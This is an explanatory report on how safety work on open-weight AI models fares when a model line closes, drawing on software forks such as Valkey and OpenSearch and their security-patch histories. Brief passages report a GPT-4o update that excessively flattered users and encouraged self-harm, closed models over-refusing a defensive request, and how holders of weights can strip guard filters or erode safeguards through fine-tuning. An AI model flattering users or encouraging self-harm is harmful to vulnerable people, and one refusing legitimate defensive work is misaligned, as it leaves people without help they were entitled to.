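# What happens to safety work when an open-weight model line closes and others carry it on

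## Open weights, relicensing and forks: the basic ideas

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and others have published such models, which other people adapt, compress and build products on. A developer that publishes one model is not obliged to publish the next. Meta released the weights of its Llama language models and then, in spring 2026, announced their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026).

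Llama stayed in circulation. *hf derivatives monthly*, a table of statistics on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, lists 38,818 modified copies built on 72 of Meta's models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) also counted more than 500 million downloads in 2025 of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which date from 2024, though automated systems account for part of any such count.

If someone finds a phrasing that gets Llama 3.1 to give instructions it should refuse, its thousands of modified copies need to be tested for the same fault and repaired if they have it. While a model line (successive models from one developer under one name) stays open, the original developer can include a repair in the next version. Once the line closes, testing and repair are left to people who did not train the model, and may not happen at all.

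In software, the companies behind the search engine Elasticsearch, the cloud-configuration tool Terraform and the database Redis each adopted a more restrictive licence, and outsiders continued development from the last version they could freely use. How far these precedents apply to models depends first on what a model's users download.

### What is in a weights file

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications involving very large tables of numbers. These numbers are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the network's output fits the training data, and a weights file stores the final values. A small companion file describes the network's layout so that standard software can run the model.

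Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 1.6 terabytes. Meta reports that two desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory can hold the entire model, which requires each parameter to take up at most a little more than a byte. Storing parameters at lower precision to save space is called quantization, and it is one of the most common changes people make to a published model.

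People write source code in lines that others can read, so a maintainer who receives a bug report can usually find the faulty lines and change only those. But a weights file has no line that holds the rule "refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent", because the refusal comes from billions of numbers acting together. Developers usually change it through more training, which shifts many of those numbers at once and can unintentionally disturb other behaviour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even fine-tuning (further training on new examples) with harmless, commonly used data can erode a model's safeguards.

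The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data together with its training code. LexBlog notes, from a legal perspective, that code alone is often not enough to inspect or modify an AI system. Developers rarely publish the rest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. This is why such releases are described by the narrower term "open weights". Whoever takes over such a model gets the weights but not the means to recreate them. They can train the model further, but they cannot remove a bad batch of data and rerun the original training, even if they could afford to.

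### Licences, forks and derivatives

A licence sets out what the owner of a work lets other people do with it, such as copy it, change it or sell products based on it. One model can carry several licences because its code, weights and data each have their own terms, as Sijbrandij (2023) explained in *AI weights are not open "source"*. Some model licences also forbid particular uses. It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. RedMonk notes that if it does not, developers cannot rely on the open source licences that depend on it.

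Relicensing means putting future versions of a project under different terms, usually more restrictive ones. The Chinese developer Moonshot gave its K3 model a more restrictive licence than K2, while Alibaba moved to a less restrictive licence for one size of its Qwen 3.8 models.

In a fork, people other than a project's original developer continue developing it from the last version they are allowed to use. People were modifying others' code long before anyone wrote licences to encourage it. Kelkar (2026) recounts in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that Bell Labs let universities have its Unix operating system for as little as 150 dollars, and that their laboratories adapted it to their own needs on condition that they kept the changes in-house.

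A derivative is any modified copy of a model, whether or not anyone maintains it. Of the 38,818 derivatives of Meta's models, 21,056 are fine-tuned, 13,225 are adapters (small files of extra weights that leave the original weights unchanged), and 3,597 are quantized copies. People also merge models by combining the weights of several, but the table lists no merged models for any of its twenty organisations, so merges must be counted in other columns or left out.

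Counts of a model family's derivatives depend a good deal on who is counting. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000.

Probably few of these are forks in any useful sense. A fork needs someone to keep maintaining it, and about half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total. The closest thing to a regular maintainer may be an intermediary such as Unsloth, a community account that republishes models in quantized and ready-to-tune form, although repackaging a model is not the same as repairing it. Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google.

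Open core is a strategy in which a developer publishes a basic version and keeps further features for paying or hosted users. Meta's range in late 2026 looks something like this. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Muse Spark Open is available for download while the more advanced Muse Wonder is proprietary. The features a developer keeps back may include some safety features.

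### What counts as safety work

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. Typically the developer shows the model many requests paired with good answers, then rewards the kinds of response it prefers. This training changes the weights, so every downloaded copy includes its effects. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, RedMonk writes that when Hugging Face came under attack in 2026 and asked leading closed models for help, they declined because of their guardrails, and the company turned to the open-weight model GLM to defend itself. A derivative that refuses less than the original is therefore not necessarily less safe.

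Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that its faults can be fixed. Testers rephrase forbidden requests, present them as fiction, switch languages, or spread the requests over several turns of conversation. With an open-weight model, they can also alter the weights, since an attacker could do the same.

An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model's abilities or behaviour. A simple one gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests and records the share it refuses. Running the same list on an original model and its derivative allows a direct comparison, which red-teaming seldom does. However, a fixed list can only catch the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

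A guard model is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Developers can publish one alongside the weights, and a conscientious operator will run it. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the main model can switch off such external filters with trivial effort.

Hosted safeguards are the filters, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans that an operator runs on its own servers. They aren't in the weights file, so someone who downloads the model doesn't get them, and a company that offers the same model as a service has to build its own.

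### Four events called "going closed"

People use the phrase for at least four different things, and these leave users in quite different positions.

**The successor is not published.** Users keep the old model and the right to modify and share it under its licence, but they don't get whatever the developer learned afterwards. If the new model resists an attack that works on the old one, they cannot obtain the improved weights. Outsiders may need months to be sure that the weights are being withheld, because US developers have often taken a hundred days or more to publish weights after announcing a model, according to RedMonk.

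**The successor is published under narrower terms.** Users can inspect the newer weights, and many can simply switch to them. Muse Spark Open comes with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", and Meta gave it additional safety training because it was going to be open. A business that falls outside those terms may have to stay on the older model even though a better-protected one exists. In software, it might hope for a backport, which means applying a fix made for a newer version to an older or forked one, though the licence may forbid copying the code. With two separately trained models, there are no changed lines of code to copy, so a maintainer would normally have to train the older model separately to produce the same behaviour.

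**The developer withdraws a published model** by deleting the files from its download page. People who already have copies can normally keep using them under the original terms, unless those terms provide for ending the permission. The copies keep working even if that permission ends, and Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing them. Anyone without a copy, including people who used the model only through the developer's servers, has to find one that someone else has uploaded and should check that it is the original.

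**Maintenance stops.** The files and licence stay as they were, but nobody answers when users report a fault. This is the hardest of the four to notice, as there is often no announcement. It easily happens together with an unpublished successor, because developers tend to improve a model line by releasing new versions rather than repairing old ones. Public attention does not make up for the lost maintenance, since Hugging Face puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 24% named ongoing maintenance and updates as a challenge in using open models.

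### When a fork keeps safety work

In all four cases users keep the weights they already have. To say that the safety work has survived as well, one needs a stricter standard. A fork keeps safety work if:

- (a) it still behaves safely;
- (b) its maintainers can find new faults;
- (c) they can fix those faults;
- (d) they can get the fixes to users.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, a closed model, illustrates how the last three conditions can be met. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that outside testers found flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and because the model ran on the company's servers, users didn't have to install anything. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not recall. The maker of an open-weight model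 or a fork can publish a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues observe, the correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. So (d) is difficult to meet with open weights even before anyone forks them.

A model can also meet some of these conditions and fail others. An abandoned derivative might satisfy (a) for years and fail the other three because nobody is monitoring it. A well-run fork might fail (a) in its first week because a round of fine-tuning weakened its refusals, and still be the better choice a year later if its maintainers noticed and repaired the damage.

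Condition (a) needs a baseline, because thousands of derivatives were made specifically to remove safeguards, and these behave as their makers intended. The sensible baseline is the original model's performance on the same evaluations, which should measure over-refusal as well as harmful answers.

That comparison is limited by what the original developer tested and published. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025 and found that only one, gpt-oss, reported testing how the model behaves after someone deliberately tampers with it. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but anyone who forks their models has no published result to start from.

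## What three relicensed software projects and their forks did next

Finding and fixing faults in a fork takes people who keep at it for years. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) worked out who wrote the code of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis before and after each project changed its licence, and who wrote the code of their forks, OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey. Foster is director of data science at CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open source communities.

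### Why the vendors changed their licences

An open source licence lets a cloud company run a vendor's code on its own servers and charge customers for access without paying the vendor. Foster describes a sequence, often starting there, in which investors worry about profits, the vendor changes the licence to stop others reselling the software, and users who can't accept the new terms start a fork.

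The three vendors objected to different resellers. In *Amazon*, a January 2021 post, Elastic's founder accused Amazon of infringing Elastic's trademark with a product called Amazon Elasticsearch Service, and of letting customers think the two companies ran it together. Redis (2024) objected to the largest cloud providers as a group. HashiCorp, which owns Terraform, described the cloud providers as partners and objected instead to "other vendors" that sold competing products and, in its view, gave nothing substantial back. Its co-founder Armon Dadgar doubted that asking them politely would change anything, according to Runtime's *HashiCorp closes a door*.

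A vendor can change the licence only if it has sufficient rights to the code that outsiders contributed. *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* (Edge, 2023) explains that HashiCorp had those rights because it required every contributor to sign an agreement. Edge contrasts this with the Linux kernel, which has tens of thousands of copyright holders and no such agreement, so nobody could realistically relicense it. Redis didn't need an agreement because its old licence already let anyone reuse the code under other terms.

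Redis pledged in 2018 that its core database would always keep its open licence, and said much the same in 2021, but later changed the licence (Brockmeier, 2024, *The race to replace Redis*).

### How the forks began

None of the three licence changes was retroactive, so each fork could start from a version released under the old licence. The founders of a fork then need maintainers, somebody to pay them, and a new name, because the vendor keeps the trademark.

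| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old licence | Apache 2.0 | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | BSD (three-clause) |
| New licence | Server Side Public License (SSPL) or Elastic License | Business Source License 1.1 | SSPL or Redis Source Available License |
| Date of change | 3 February 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| Fork | OpenSearch | OpenTofu | Valkey |
| Start of fork | 12 April 2021 | 25 August 2023 | 28 March 2024 |
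| Fork's licence | Apache 2.0 | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | BSD (three-clause) |
| Fork's first home | Amazon | Linux Foundation | Linux Foundation |

Under all the new licences, people could still read the code and, for most purposes, use it for free. The restrictions applied to those who sold it. The SSPL, which the database company MongoDB wrote, requires anyone who offers the software as a service to publish the code of the entire service, including the tools that monitor it and back it up. HashiCorp's licence bars products that compete with the company's own, although each version of the software reverts to the old open licence after four years. Competitors also lost the right to use HashiCorp's future security patches.

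Amazon needed a fork to keep its search service going. Elastic announced the license change on 14 January 2021 and Amazon announced its fork on 21 January, according to Unix Tutorial's *Elastic Licensing and Elasticsearch Forks*. The fork followed in April. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, told customers that its hosted service would run on the new code and that they wouldn't have to change their applications.

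Terraform's users first published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to go back to an open licence. Nearly 100 companies and 365 individuals had signed it by the time Edge wrote on 23 August. The fork began two days later.

Valkey launched publicly eight days after Redis changed its licence, with Amazon, Google and Oracle among its backers. RedMonk's *The Post-Valkey World* says this has no obvious precedent, because legal approvals and choosing a name usually take longer. But the founders did not have to look for maintainers. A core team of five had made Redis's major technical decisions, and two of them, one from Amazon and one from Alibaba, became maintainers of Valkey, along with engineers from Ericsson and Google. The Amazon engineer, Madelyn Olson, had already started a fork under the temporary name "placeholderkv".

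### Who wrote the code

Foster measured activity in commits, each a single recorded change to a project's code. For each project, she collected the commits to the main repository over a fixed period, usually a year, and the number of lines they added and deleted. She identified contributors' employers from their GitHub profiles and company email addresses, then filled the gaps by searching LinkedIn and asking people in the projects. Because this manual work takes so long, she did it only for people above a threshold of ten commits for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch and five for the others.

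Regulars are the people above the threshold. The percentages below are their share of all changes in the period, and people who made only a few changes account for the rest.

| Project and period | Regulars at the lead company | Their share of commits / added lines | Other regulars | Their share of commits / added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before change | 67 | 92% / 96% | 3 | 1% / under 1% |
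| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 | 91% / 96% | 2 | 1% / under 1% |
| OpenSearch, first year | 7 | 34% / 80% | 2 | 15% / 7% |
| OpenSearch, last year under Amazon | 40 | 49% / 63% | 6 | 13% / 11% |
| Terraform, year before change | 21 | 82% / 93% | 2 | 1% / under 1% |
| Terraform, year after | 24 | 91% / 90% | 2 | 1% / under 1% |
| Redis, year before change | 6 | 28% / 80% | 12 | 54% / 12% |
| Redis, six months after | 7 | 74% / 75% | 0 | 0% / 0% |

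Elastic and HashiCorp got almost no outside help with their code, so their licence changes mattered a great deal to users but hardly affected the people writing the software. InfoQ (2021) reported that when Elastic changed its licence, the developer Drew DeVault protested that the software belonged to its 1,573 contributors. But only three people outside the company had made ten or more commits in the year before the change.

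At Redis, by contrast, outsiders had made more than half the commits, and Brockmeier found that one engineer at the Chinese company Tencent had made nearly a quarter of the commits since version 7.0. Redis's employees had added far more lines of code, but Foster notes that a few very large changes inflated that figure, so the commit count is probably the fairer measure. After the license change, all twelve outside regulars dropped below the threshold, though some made one to three more commits, probably to finish work they had already started. Redis's employees roughly doubled their rate of commits, but Foster's percentages imply that total commits fell by about 30%.

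In its first year, OpenTofu had 31 contributors from ten companies and one Chinese university. One of the companies, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the added lines.

Foster counted 29 contributors from ten companies in Valkey's first six months, 18 of whom had also contributed to Redis. She says each made five or more commits, but her table includes two Samsung employees who made five between them, so the threshold must apply to companies rather than individuals. Comparing Valkey's 29 with Redis's twelve outside contributors therefore makes the fork look somewhat better staffed than it was.

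### Experienced contributors or newcomers

The obvious way to staff a fork is to bring over people who already know the code. Older successful forks, such as LibreOffice and MariaDB, mostly began this way, and so did Valkey. Its maintainers could continue the plans they had made for Redis, and their employers kept paying them.

None of OpenTofu's contributors had ever contributed to Terraform. Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr sell services built around Terraform, and the new licence threatened those services, so the companies paid their own engineers to learn the code. Amazon did much the same for OpenSearch, but it had a small head start because nine people who had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before the licence change later contributed to the fork. One was a former Elastic employee whom Amazon had hired two months before Elastic's announcement.

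So a fork can work without any of the original's contributors, which is one of Foster's main findings. It needs a company whose business depends on the software and that can afford to pay people while they learn. Most closed model lines are probably closer to Terraform than to Redis in this respect. Outsiders fine-tune the published copies but seldom help train the original, so few people outside the developer know how it was made.

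### What a neutral foundation added

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit trade association that hosts open source projects on behalf of many companies. A project there has its own governing bodies and no single corporate owner. This matters to companies thinking of contributing, because they don't want to spend their engineers' time improving a competitor's property or be surprised by another licence change.

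OpenSearch did not have this protection for its first three years. RedMonk reported that by 2024 Amazon had not persuaded any of the other giant cloud companies to commit to the project, and thought this was perhaps the most important reason OpenSearch had done little to slow Elasticsearch. Customers were choosing between Elastic, which worked on little else, and Amazon, which had hundreds of other projects. Valkey's customers could choose among several large backers from the start.

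Foster found that the two forks that began at the foundation had contributors from a wider range of employers than OpenSearch did. With three cases, it is hard to tell how much of this difference the foundation caused. Both forks already had several companies behind them when they joined, and most of Valkey's range of employers carried over from Redis.

OpenSearch is the better test because Amazon handed it to the foundation on 16 September 2024. Foster reports that its contributors were already slowly becoming more diverse by then. This is true when measured by added lines, as the share written by Amazon's regular contributors had fallen from 80% to 63%. But after three years Amazon was still very much in charge. Its regulars' share of commits had risen from 34% to 49%, while that of outside regulars had slipped from 15% to 13%. A single employee of the software company Aiven wrote about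 three quarters of the lines that outside regulars added.

At the handover the project had more than 200 maintainers and 700 million downloads, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Linux Foundation Announces OpenSearch Software Foundation*. A year later OpenSearch reported over 1,000 maintainers across 133 repositories, over 3,300 contributors and more than 400 contributing organisations. These are the project's own figures, and they include anyone who contributed anything to any repository, so they can't be compared with Foster's.

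The companies' contributions are more convincing. Uber built a new way of loading data, NVIDIA helped add support for its graphics chips, and SAP and SAS worked together on meeting a cryptography standard for regulated industries. These companies were adding what they needed themselves, which is a good reason to expect them to stay. OpenSearch's top tier of paying members now includes IBM, SAP and Uber as well as Amazon.

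Public support for a fork is a poor guide to who will do the work. More than 100 companies had signed the OpenTofu manifesto by the time of the fork, but only eleven organisations made five or more commits in the first year. The Linux Foundation (2024) named five companies as supporters when it launched Valkey, but two of them, Oracle and Snap, do not appear in Foster's table of commits for the first six months. Tencent and Huawei, which the announcement did not name, made well over a third of the commits in that table.

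### Relicensed projects without a lasting fork

Foster chose her cases because they had forks, and most relicensed projects do not. Vendors moved about 18 projects to non-open licences between 2018 and late 2024. Besides the three forks in her study, she found only two that had lasted, and both came out of the same licence changes as forks in her study. One was a fork of Kibana, Elastic's companion product to Elasticsearch, and the other was a fork of Vault, HashiCorp's tool for storing passwords and keys.

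HashiCorp (2023) changed the licence of eight products on the same day and in the same way, which is close to a natural experiment. Terraform and Vault got forks that lasted, but Consul, Boundary, Nomad, Waypoint, Packer and Vagrant did not, at least by the time Foster looked. The licence can't explain the difference. More likely, too few companies depended on the other six heavily enough to pay for engineers.

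MongoDB is the best-known relicensed project without a lasting fork. It adopted the SSPL in late 2018, and the major Linux distributions soon stopped including the database. Brockmeier reports that by early 2024 the company's annual revenue had reached $1.68 billion, up more than 30% in a year, although it was still losing money. Many customers evidently preferred to pay MongoDB to run the database for them, and people who buy a hosted service have little reason to maintain its code.

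Forks can also fade after a good start. KeyDB split from Redis in 2019 because its founders wanted the database to use several processor cores at once, not because of a licence. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, bought it in 2022 and made all of its code open source. By 2024 it lacked many features of Redis 7. Snap was its only sponsor, and its lead developer had little time for problems that did not affect Snap. Valkey's founders considered building on KeyDB but decided it had diverged too far from Redis. Some users were happy with it, including a Debian contributor whose company had moved over from Redis 6 without trouble.

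### The vendors return to open source

Elastic added an open source licence, the AGPL, as an option on 29 August 2024. Redis did the same on 1 May 2025, starting with Redis 8. The AGPL is stricter than either project's original licence, since a company that modifies the software and offers it as a service must share its changes. Both vendors kept their restrictive licences for customers who prefer them.

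Each company presented the episode as a success. Elastic wrote that it had expected a fork and that the change had been painful but had worked. It said Amazon was now fully invested in its own product and customers no longer confused that product with Elastic's. This fits Elastic's complaint in 2021, which was largely about the name.

Redis's explanation is harder to accept. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025), the chief executive, wrote that the license change had achieved its goal because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork. But in March 2024, the company had said it wanted cloud providers to sign licensing agreements before offering new versions. Microsoft agreed. Amazon and Google, two of Redis's largest resellers, instead backed the fork, Valkey, which let them avoid paying Redis.

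Trollope also admitted that the change had hurt the company's relationship with its community. antirez, who created Redis and rejoined the company in late 2024, wrote that developers had never accepted the SSPL as an open licence and that people inside the company had long argued for the AGPL. He also wanted his own new code to be open source. Foster cites a RedMonk analysis of several relicensing vendors, which found no evidence that relicensing had improved their financial results.

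### The forks in 2026

The forks have continued since the vendors relented, which suggests that the licences were not the only reason for them. In April 2026, eleven months after Redis became open source again, RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) compared commits to Valkey and Redis. Apart from two months in 2025, Valkey had kept up a slightly faster pace of commits. It also usually had more active contributors, though typically fewer than ten more.

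Amazon employs 30 of those contributors, by far the most. Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google each have at least three, and two people from Ericsson contribute far more than their number would suggest. Redis still writes most of its own project, and many outsiders each contribute a little. RedMonk concludes that Valkey is not declining the way most forks do. It discloses that Amazon and Google are among its clients, but anyone can check the commits. The commits show that people are working on Valkey, but they don't show how many companies use it or how quickly its developers fix security holes.

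OpenSearch passed two billion downloads in July 2026, according to OpenSearch (2026). Its count of contributing organisations was still "over 400", the same as a year earlier, so the rapid growth that followed its move to the foundation may have levelled off. The competition has not hurt Elasticsearch much. Elastic had 99 regular contributors of its own in the year before it reopened the code, up from 67 before the fork existed.

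## Security fixes after a software fork

A fork inherits the original project's security flaws along with its code. If someone discovers one of these flaws years after the split, both projects have to fix it, and the first to publish a fix also shows attackers where to look in the other.

Whoever finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the project's security contact, and both sides keep it secret until a fix is ready, an arrangement known as an embargo. The developers write a patch to remove the flaw and backport it to the older versions they still support. They then release the new versions with an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the safe versions. A catalogue number, such as CVE-2025-49844, lets people check whether two advisories concern the same flaw. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the new version, and many must first wait for their Linux distribution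 or hosting company to supply it.

### The Redis scripting flaw of 2025

Redis lets users run short scripts written in a language called Lua. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, researchers from the security company Wiz reported a flaw in this feature that could let a malicious script take control of the server. Wiz's *RediShell* (2025) dates the report to 16 May and Redis's public bulletin to 3 October, twenty weeks later.

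The flaw was older than the forks. *Security Advisory* (Lakhani, 2025) listed every Redis release with Lua scripting as vulnerable, including the version from which Valkey split in March 2024. Redict, a much smaller fork, had the flaw too. Its founder, Drew DeVault, the developer who had protested against Elastic's licence change, announced its first stable release two weeks after Redis changed its own licence (DeVault, 2024, *Redict 7.3.0 is now available*).

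| CVE-2025-49844 | Redis | Valkey | Redict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice of the fix | 3 October 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 8 October 2025 |
| First fixed versions | 8.2.2, 8.0.4, 7.4.6, 7.2.11 | 8.1.4, 8.0.6, 7.2.11 | 7.3.6 |
| Project's own rating | Critical (10 out of 10) | High | Important |

Redis's advisory and Valkey's *Lua Use-After-Free may lead to remote code execution* (2025) give the dates for the two larger projects. A Fedora notice on LWN, a Linux news site, also dates Valkey 8.0.6 to 3 October. Wiz had reported the flaw to Redis, yet Valkey had patches ready for three version lines on the day Redis went public. Valkey's maintainers almost certainly knew about the flaw in advance, although the two projects had been competing for eighteen months and neither advisory mentions the other.

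Redict's release came five days later and, according to *Redict 7.3.6 is now available* (DeVault, 2025), contained only security fixes. Until then, anyone could read about a flaw that Redict had not yet fixed. Administrators could have protected themselves by blocking Lua scripts, a workaround Valkey suggested, but only if they realised that an advisory about Redis or Valkey also applied to Redict.

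The difference in ratings could also delay a fix. A company that installs critical updates at once and the rest at the end of the month would have patched its Redis servers before its Valkey servers. The disagreement was partly about whether an attacker needs to log in first. Redis and Valkey both wrote that a login was necessary, but Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) states that it was not. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-49844* (2025) gives the flaw high priority because it is "likely easy to exploit in the default configuration".

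Valkey also published advisories for only some of the flaws it patched. Redis disclosed four flaws in Lua scripting, and runZero's *Latest Valkey vulnerabilities* notes that Valkey wrote its own advisory for only one of them, though its release notes list all four. This probably did little harm, because the same new versions fixed all four.

Redis made a more serious mistake when its advisory gave the wrong number for a fixed version of its commercial product. Lakhani corrected its list of fixed versions on 27 October and again on 30 October. Some customers may have spent more than three weeks on a vulnerable version that Redis had told them was safe.

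### Which fixes a fork may copy

Redis can copy any fix from Valkey because Valkey kept the BSD licence, but Valkey can copy a fix from the newest Redis only by accepting one of Redis's newer licences for that code. Even the AGPL, one of those licences, has conditions that the BSD licence lacks. OpenTofu is in a similar position with HashiCorp's fixes.

While Redis keeps patching version 7.2, the last line it published under the BSD licence, a fork can still take fixes from that version and use them freely. Techzine's *Redis 8.2 available with significant performance improvements* gives February 2026 as the end of support for 7.2, 23 months after the licence change. Redis seems to have kept patching it a little longer, because a vulnerability record that OSV (2026) published on 7 May lists 7.2.14 as containing the fix for a new flaw.

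That record is filed under KeyDB, the older fork, but it describes Redis and appears to use Redis's version numbers. Valkey has its own 7.2.14, which fixes a different flaw from July 2026. Redis and Valkey both count upwards from 7.2.4, where they split, so an administrator who knows only that a server runs "7.2.14" can't tell which flaws it has.

When no freely licensed fix is available, a fork's developers can still read the advisory and write their own. Redis disclosed three more serious flaws in May 2026, all of which were also in Valkey. Public notes from the Linux distribution Debian (*CVE-2026-23479*, *CVE-2026-23631* and *CVE-2026-25243*) trace each flaw to a check missing from Valkey's code. Valkey's developers fixed them through separate changes and released the fixes in version 8.1.7. An experienced developer can often add a missing check in a few lines without copying Redis's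 fix.

Larger fixes are harder to reproduce. Debian decided not to fix one of the three flaws in its oldest Redis package because the patch relied on a mechanism that the old version lacked, and backporting it would have been too invasive. A fork that has changed a lot since the split can face the same difficulty, although Debian's case had nothing to do with licences.

A fork may also have to repeat the work if the first fix is incomplete. One of the May flaws concerned the command that restores saved data. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66373* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded that the original fix had left a related fault in Redis. Two days later, Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-63639* (2026) described what appears to be the same fault in Valkey. Because the catalogue numbers differed, a search for Redis's number would not have found Valkey's fixed versions.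 Debian's *CVE-2026-63639* ends with a reminder to "check redis and redict".

### A fix copied from the fork to the original

The original project sometimes needs a fix that was first made in the fork. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21863* (2026) records a flaw that became public on 23 February 2026, with fixes already available for four Valkey version lines. Valkey servers in a cluster did not properly check the size of incoming messages, so a malformed message could crash them. A Debian contributor who signed as Salvatore then reported that Redis and Redict had equivalent flaws.

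Debian published its fix for Valkey on 5 April, according to Tenable's *Debian dsa-6198* (2026). Xu's (2026) corresponding change for Redis in Debian's stable release is dated 13 May. Debian users of Redis therefore waited at least five weeks longer than users of its fork, Valkey.

The licence allowed Debian to copy Valkey's patch into its Redis package, and someone did so word for word, but the patch was wrong for Redis. Debian's maintainer, Lamb, quoted Xu's explanation when he corrected it. Valkey puts the new checks in a separate function that returns 0 for an invalid message and 1 for a valid one. Redis does its checks inside a longer function, where 0 means that the connection has been freed and 1 means that it is still alive. The copied lines returned 0 for a malformed message, so the rest of Redis would treat a live connection as freed.

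After two years of separate development, the two projects differed enough that a patch that was correct in one was wrong when copied exactly into the other. Xu could find the mistake by comparing the two functions line by line, which nobody can do with the weights of two models.

### From release to installation

Companies that run the software for their customers can install a fix themselves. Redis had already patched its hosted service when it announced the 2025 scripting flaw. The hosting company Aiven made the new Valkey version mandatory on 8 October, five days after its release, according to its *CVE-2025-49844*. VMware's packaged version of Valkey took longer, and Broadcom's *Product Release Advisory* (2025) announced the fix on 28 October.

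Linux distributions vary even more, taking from two days to more than eleven weeks to deliver Valkey fixes for the three flaws of May 2026. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260509120* (2026) dates Fedora's update to 9 May, two days after the OSV record. SUSE's *Security update for valkey* (2026) followed on 18 May, and an update from Red Hat (2026) on 16 June. Debian's stable release still had the older Valkey package in late July, when the notes on the follow-up flaw appeared.

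Some of this delay comes from the way distributions work. Debian's stable release generally patches the version it already has, so that an update changes nothing else. For the 2025 scripting flaw, Debian patched Redis 7.0.15, although Redis's own list of fixed releases includes no 7.0 version. Debian's *CVE-2025-49844* shows how a fork adds to the workload, since Redis, Valkey and Redict each needed a bug report and a fixed package. When the July flaw appeared, Amazon Linux planned no fix for its Redis 6 package, and its Valkey fix was still pending.

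These dates show when people could get a fix. They may have installed it much later.

### Studies of missed patches

People watch Redis unusually closely. Most forks on GitHub have no advisories to compare, so researchers look for missed patches by comparing code. They take a bug fix from one project, find the corresponding code in its fork, and check whether it resembles the faulty version or the repaired one.

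The tool PaReco automates this comparison. It breaks code into small units, such as names and symbols, and looks for matching sequences, so it can recognise a passage even after some editing. *MOVis* (Delgado Cervantes, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports that PaReco has found thousands of missed patches across real projects. The paper presents its own tool, which displays the repaired and unrepaired code side by side, because PaReco's written output does little to help developers work out where a fix should go or how to adapt it.

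*Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) looks at forks whose developers have reorganised the code since the split. The researchers selected 14 active Java pairs from an existing collection of 364 pairs of related GitHub projects. For each pair, they ran PaReco on bug fixes made between the split and 15 May 2025. They counted a patch as missed if at least one block of code it changed was absent from the other project.

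This broad definition includes patches that a fork has partly adopted, and ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. A fork might also lack a patch because it has removed the feature concerned. But choosing only active projects leaves out abandoned forks, which probably miss the most fixes. The thousands of cases show that forks commonly miss fixes, but without knowing how many they adopted, we can't tell what share they miss. We also can't tell how many of the gaps are dangerous.

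### What a fork needs to keep up

Valkey has kept up with Redis so far, most obviously because several companies pay people to work on it. Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, counted 49 contributors by late 2025, up from 18 in the month after the fork. Madelyn Olson, who published Valkey's advisory on the scripting flaw, already knew the code from Redis.

Redict kept up with security fixes for about a year and a half. Its release list runs from 7.3.0 to 7.3.6, and every release after the first was a security update. Limiting the work to repairs is a sensible plan for a small fork. But 7.3.6, released to fix the 2025 scripting flaw, was still the newest version in Debian a year later.

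Debian's packagers have had to do some of the work since then. *News for package redict* shows that Debian removed Redict on 29 April 2026 from the packages intended for its next stable release. The packager Maytham Alsudany uploaded a new package on 8 May with a fix for the flaw in cluster messages, and Redict returned ten days later. But in late 2026, Debian still listed all three May flaws as unfixed in Redict. By then it had scheduled the package for removal again, on 11 November, because of another serious bug.

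The licence problem can't explain this. Redict uses the LGPL, which requires changes to Redict's code to stay under the same terms but lets the project include BSD code such as Valkey's. Redict could therefore have adapted Valkey's fixes at any time after May. Most likely nobody had the time.

Advance notice of a flaw helps only if someone can act on it. In 2024 Redict announced that a release on 1 October would fix three flaws still under embargo, which shows that even a small fork could learn about flaws before the public did. The early notice gave its maintainers time to prepare a patch, and the announcement gave its users time to plan an upgrade. A project that first learns of a flaw from a public advisory has to do the same work while attackers are reading that advisory too.

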